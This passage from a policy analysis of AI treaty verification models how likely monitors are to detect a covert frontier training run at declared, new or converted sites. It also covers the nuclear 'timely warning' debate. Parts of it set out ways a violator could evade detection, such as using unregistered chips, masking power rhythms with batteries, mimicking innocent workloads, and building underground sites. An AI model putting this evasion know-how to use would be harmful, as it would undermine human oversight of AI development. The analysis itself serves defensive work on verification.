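A copied model still needs chips to run. One with 1 trillion parameters, all of them active, performs about 2 trillion operations for each token. If the chips achieve 10% of their peak speed, each H100-equivalent produces 50 tokens a second. At 20 tokens a second for each conversation, the reference cluster could support 125,000 conversations at once, while an undeclared cluster at the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips could support 40. A 16-bit version of the model would exceed the draft's memory limit of 1,280 GB, but an 8-bit version would fit.

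Seizing the chips can keep a violator from using its model across an economy or an army. Baker and colleagues design their verification methods to cover mass deployment as well as training, but only when a developer uses thousands of chips for several months. Neither seizure nor verification would do much to prevent harms that need only a few copies of the model, such as help with building a biological weapon.

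The same seizure prevents further runs. In a year, 50,000 H100-equivalents could complete six more runs the size of the reference run, or a single one six times as large. Scher and colleagues' draft also provides for sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of projects to build superintelligence. The other parties also learn from a late finding that restraint is no longer equal, so they can strengthen their defences or reconsider their own limits.

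Finally, the prospect of eventual exposure can deter a violation. At the 20% yearly chance of detection used earlier, the chance of exposure rises from 3.5% during the reference run to 67% within five years, if the project remains as easy to detect afterwards. A penalty that applied only if the violator was caught during the run would have to be about 29 times the gain from the run to deter it, compared with 1.5 times if it applied to exposure at any time within five years.

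This calculation assumes that the violator cares as much about a penalty in five years as about one today, and that other governments would still impose it. The calculation fails if the finished model makes the violator too powerful to punish. The prospect of late detection therefore deters a violator seeking a modest advantage much more than one seeking superintelligence.

### The "timely warning" debate

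Nuclear policymakers have argued since the 1970s over whether detection is any use if it comes too late to prevent a weapon. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in 1976 that countries could come very close to a bomb without breaking any rules, by separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel and stockpiling it under inspection. If they later diverted it, other governments might have too little time to respond even if inspectors detected the diversion promptly. On this view, the remedy was to keep countries from holding such material.

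The US *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)* turned the idea into a legal test. Before approving the reprocessing of fuel that the United States had supplied, officials had to give foremost consideration to whether the United States would receive timely warning of a diversion, well before the country could make a bomb. A finding that came too late for that could still have consequences, because the Act ended nuclear cooperation with any country that had conducted a nuclear explosion. The prospect of that penalty could deter a country that depended on American fuel.

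The dispute that followed was largely about what could count as warning. Under one reading, this was a technical question of how long detection and bomb-making would take. The other let officials also consider a country's political reliability, which made it easier to approve reprocessing by allies. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* addressed whether the Reagan administration's interpretation was consistent with the Act, and whether the United States would learn in time if someone stole or diverted its plutonium. Science for Peace complained that the warning would come almost entirely from "vague, political statements and evaluations" instead of concrete safeguards. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, describes the policy's history from 1978 to 1996 as "systematic dismantling".

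Wasil and colleagues set a similar test for AI, that a violation be detected before it yields any "meaningful unauthorized advantage". A finding after day 58 would clearly fail this test. It's unclear whether a finding on day 6, when the violator already has a checkpoint trained with 10^25 FLOP, would pass, because they don't say how large an advantage must be to count as meaningful.

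## Testing a whole monitoring regime on one example

One way to judge a monitoring regime is to run the same violation through it by every route open to the violator, and work out how likely monitors are to notice by certain dates. For the reference run, consider three routes:

- training at a declared site, disguised as permitted work
- building a new undeclared site
- converting an existing building, such as an ordinary data center, into an undeclared site

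The simplest regime relies on intelligence alone. The next adds satellites and energy records, another adds inspections, and the full regime also has continuous chip reports and site sensors.

*How to Catch a GPU* similarly divides enforcement into three tasks. Monitors have to stop anyone from using already monitored chips to break the agreement, keep new chips from going unmonitored, and find hidden existing chips. A violator at a declared site has to evade only the first control. A violator at an undeclared site needs chips that evaded one of the other two, or chips it has removed from a declared site.

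### The assumptions

| Input | Value | Basis | Section that derives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 20% chance of a signal each year | Illustrative, though five past programmes imply about 22% | Relying on intelligence alone |
| Preparation at a new site | 233 days | Measured at Colossus 2 | Finding undeclared sites |
| Preparation on the other routes | 60 days | Illustrative | Working out how long a covert run takes |
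| Satellites and energy records, new site | 60% before the run, 70% by day 29, 75% by day 58 | Illustrative | Finding undeclared sites |
| Satellites and energy records, converted site | 5%, 10% and 15% by the same dates | Illustrative | Finding undeclared sites |
| Inspections of declared sites | Random visits, 30 days apart on average, each with a 50% chance of recognising a violation | Illustrative | Scheduling inspections against a run that can pause |
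| Chip reports | 95% before the run, if the chips are on the register | Illustrative | Setting how often chips report |
| Site sensors | 87% within a day | Simulated by Kimpson and colleagues | Watching power and network traffic |
| Unregistered chips | 50% chance that the violator has enough for the run | Illustrative | Relying on intelligence alone |
| Time from signal to finding | 58 days without inspections, 29 days with them | Illustrative | From an ambiguous anomaly to a compliance finding |

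Most of these inputs are invented, so the differences between routes and regimes are more informative than any single percentage. Fifty-eight days is optimistic for the enquiry, since the arms control cases discussed earlier took between six months and six years.

Inspectors can't find a hidden building by chance, but they can notice chips missing from the declared sites they visit. In both undeclared routes, the violator is assumed to remove any registered chips 60 days before the run. With weekly reports and a 14-day grace period, those chips would count as overdue within 21 days of removal, well before training starts.

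The figure for unregistered chips is the hardest to choose. The estimate quoted under *Additional research for Plan A* is that China could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's chips. If the world had five million H100-equivalents, that would be 5,000 to 70,000, and the reference run would need an amount near the top of that range. If the world had 200 million, as Plan A assumes for 2029, even the bottom of the range would be 200,000, four times what the run needs. A 50% chance is a compromise between these cases, and it becomes too low as the world's stock of chips grows.

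### How to combine layers

If layers of monitoring fail independently, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each:

chance of a signal = 1 − (chance of escaping layer 1 × chance of escaping layer 2 × …)

At a new site, for example, the violator has an 87% chance of escaping intelligence before the run and a 40% chance of escaping satellites and energy records. It escapes both 35% of the time, so the chance of a signal is 65%.

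This is the reason to combine several imperfect methods. Wasil and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent". But sometimes several methods miss the same run for the same reason, and multiplying their miss rates then makes a regime look much better than it is.

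An incomplete register of chips has this effect on undeclared sites. Inspectors who count chips and monitors who wait for chip reports both compare what they see with the register, so neither can miss a chip that was never on it. By day 29, the inspectors' counts have a 61% chance of failing to reveal the diversion, and the chip reports have a 52.5% chance. Multiplying these gives a 32% chance that both fail. The true figure is 51%, because half the time both fail for the same reason. The correct method is to work out the two cases separately:

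chance that both fail = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.227 × 0.05) = 51%

In the first case, the violator has enough unregistered chips and always escapes both checks. In the second case, the counts fail 22.7% of the time and the reports fail 5% of the time.

Repeated checks by a single monitor can also miss a run for the same reason each time. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, 13% of the best-disguised runs escaped detection for a whole day, which would be practically impossible if each five-minute window of power readings were an independent chance to notice a run. The hardest to detect were those whose power draw rose and fell about once a second. This rhythm stayed much the same all day, so a run that was hard to detect in one window remained so in the next.

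Dependence can also come from the way monitors work together. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), inspectors looking for secret nuclear facilities rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies as well as their own limited information. An assessor who treated the tip and the resulting inspection as two separate chances of finding the site would count the tip twice. The inspection makes a finding quicker and more certain, but it happens only if somebody has already noticed something.

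### Results for each route and regime

For a converted site under the full regime, the violator has a 94.7% chance of escaping detection by intelligence by day 29, a 90% chance of escaping satellites and energy records, and a 51% chance of escaping both checks against the register. Multiplying these gives a 43% chance of escaping all of them, so the chance of a signal is 57%. The other results come from the same calculation. Each regime also includes all the methods in the rows above it for the same route.

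| Route | Regime | Signal before the run | Signal by day 29 | Signal by day 58 | Finding by day 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site | Intelligence only | 4% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| | Satellites and energy records added | 4% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| | Inspections added | 4% | 42% | 65% | 42% |
| | Chip reports and site sensors added | 4% | 92% | 95% | 92% |
| New undeclared site | Intelligence only | 13% | 15% | 16% | 13% |
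| | Satellites and energy records added | 65% | 74% | 79% | 65% |
| | Inspections added | 76% | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| | Chip reports and site sensors added | 82% | 87% | 89% | 87% |
| Converted undeclared site | Intelligence only | 4% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| | Satellites and energy records added | 8% | 15% | 21% | 8% |
| | Inspections added | 37% | 48% | 55% | 48% |
| | Chip reports and site sensors added | 53% | 57% | 60% | 57% |

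The last column accounts for the enquiry. Without inspections, the enquiry lasts 58 days, so only a signal before the run starts can lead to a finding by day 58. With inspections, a signal by day 29 is early enough.

A violator who knows the regime will choose the route with the lowest chance of a finding. With intelligence alone, that chance is 4%. Adding satellites and energy records makes a new site much riskier for the violator, but the chance stays at 4% because the violator can train at a declared site instead. Inspections raise it to 42%. Chip reports and sensors then more than double the chance at a declared site, but the violator switches to a converted building, so the lowest chance rises only to 57%.

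*How to Catch a GPU* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It finds that existing proposals give more attention to controlling monitored facilities than to finding hidden ones, although hidden capacity determines whether verification succeeds. It also warns against concentrating all research on hidden capacity, because progress there may be harder.

The full regime still falls well short of the 90% chance of detection that nuclear inspectors use for high assurance. To reach 90% at a converted site, the parties would have to cut the chance that the violator has enough unregistered chips from 50% to about 11%, and better sensors at declared sites would not help.

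The 92% figure for declared sites also needs caution. Sensors rarely give a signal before training begins, and an enquiry takes 29 days, so even an alarm on the first day leads to a finding on day 30, when the run is 52% complete. The violator would keep that checkpoint. If a battery hid the power rhythm from the meter and no other sensor made up for the loss, the chance of a finding at a declared site would fall back to 42%, and declared sites would again be the violator's best route. However, the disguise behind the 87% figure would nearly double the length of the run, giving monitors longer to act.

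### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and shows the chance of a finding before the run is complete, on whichever route is easiest for the violator. With no inputs changed, that chance is 42% with inspections and 57% with the full regime.

| Input changed | New value | With inspections | Full regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used | 25,000 | 60% | 63% |
| | 100,000 | 4% | 4% |
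| Total FLOP that monitors must prevent | 2 × 10^26 | 60% | 63% |
| | 5 × 10^25 | 4% | 4% |
| Average time between visits | 15 days | 55% | 57% |
| | 60 days | 26% | 56% |
| Enquiry time | 14.5 days | 52% | 59% |
| | 58 days | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of enough unregistered chips | 25% | 42% | 78% |
| | 100% | 15% | 15% |

With inspections, the number of chips and the legal threshold affect the result most. Their effects are identical in this example because both change how long the violator needs. With the full regime, the register matters slightly more than either. The time between visits matters a lot when inspections are the main defence, but hardly at all once monitors have chip reports and sensors.

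The 4% figures result from a sharp threshold. With 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days, as long as the enquiry, so even an alarm in the first hour of training leads to a finding too late. With 90,000 chips, the run takes 32 days, and the full regime has a 54% chance of reaching a finding in time. Assessors should therefore first check whether the enquiry is shorter than the run. If it isn't, better sensors can't help, and monitors have to detect the preparations for the run.

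The legal thresholds in actual proposals differ by far more than the factor of two in the table. Under the 10^24 FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues, the reference cluster would exceed the limit in 14 hours. To reach a finding before then, a 29-day enquiry would have to begin about 28 days before training started. At a declared site, the chance of a finding in time would be about 2% under either regime.

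*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies the related problem of a country that is behind in AI and might abandon a pause to try to catch up. It finds that the monitoring needed to deter this is inversely proportional to the time catching up would take. In its main example, that time is 12 months. If the country had as much computing power as the leader, catching up would take 4.4 months and deterrence would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A faster response to violations also makes the agreement last longer, and can determine whether two nearly equal countries can begin one at all.

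Doubling the yearly chance of detection by intelligence, from 20% to 40%, adds only three percentage points to the full regime's result. The power needed per chip also has little effect on the easiest route. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 1.2 kW each, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028. At the 2028 ratio, the reference cluster would need only 22 MW. If this halved the chance that satellites and energy records reveal a new site, the full regime's chance of a finding at such a site would fall from 87% to 72%, but a converted site would still be easier to hide.

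Changing one input at a time can miss bad combinations, so an assessor should also try several pessimistic values together. *Verification for International AI Governance* openly combines pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. Spreading training out would make satellites less useful. If algorithms also became three times as efficient, the violator could train an equally good model in 19 days, which is less time than the enquiry takes.

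### Errors to look for in an assessment

Measuring detection time from the wrong starting point can make a method look better than it is. A method that detects a site 200 days after work begins would find one like Colossus 2 before its first training step. At a converted building, the whole project lasts only 118 days, so the same method would detect it 82 days after it ended.

With inspections, an alarm is more likely than a finding before the run ends. There is a 65% chance that somebody notices something wrong at a declared site by then, but only a 42% chance of a finding.

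Average detection times can mislead when they include only the violations that monitors detected. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), which models the use of decoys to catch disloyal insiders, shows that this average rises with the length of the observation period, because a longer period also captures slower detections. For an intelligence service with a 20% yearly chance of detecting a violation, the average is about 29 days if the assessor counts only detections in the first 58 days, and about two years if the period is five years. The service is equally good in both cases, but the 29-day average leaves out the more than 96% of violations that the service would fail to detect in the first 58 days.

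An average over routes hides the weakest one. With satellites and energy records but no inspections, the average chance of a finding across the three routes is 26%, but a violator who picks the route least likely to be detected faces only a 4% chance. With the full regime, the figures are 79% and 57%. The easiest route may also be one that the assessor left out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions, mainly because large runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. No single method rules out an underwater site, though several together make one much harder to hide. According to the paper, underground sites in mines or excavated caverns would probably be much easier to maintain, and their builders could disguise the construction as ordinary mining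 or civil works.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The power test used for the 87% figure raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent work. The test's score falls during innocent work, so a covert run that began after a long quiet period would take much longer to trigger an alarm. Monitors would therefore have to restart the test regularly. If they restarted it every day at 1,000 sites, the same rate would produce about 550 false alarms a year. If each enquiry took 29 days, about 44 enquiries into innocent sites would be open at any time.

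Real data centers could produce more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues point out that large batches of ordinary AI work can have a rhythm like training, and that the test would also pick up smaller training jobs that the agreement allows. Monitors could keep a list of known innocent rhythms at each site, but an operator who knew the list could adjust a covert run to match one of them. An assessor should ask how many alarms the inspectors can investigate in the assumed time. If 44 open enquiries are too many, enquiries will take longer than the assumed 29 days, and inspectors will be less likely to reach a finding before the run ends.
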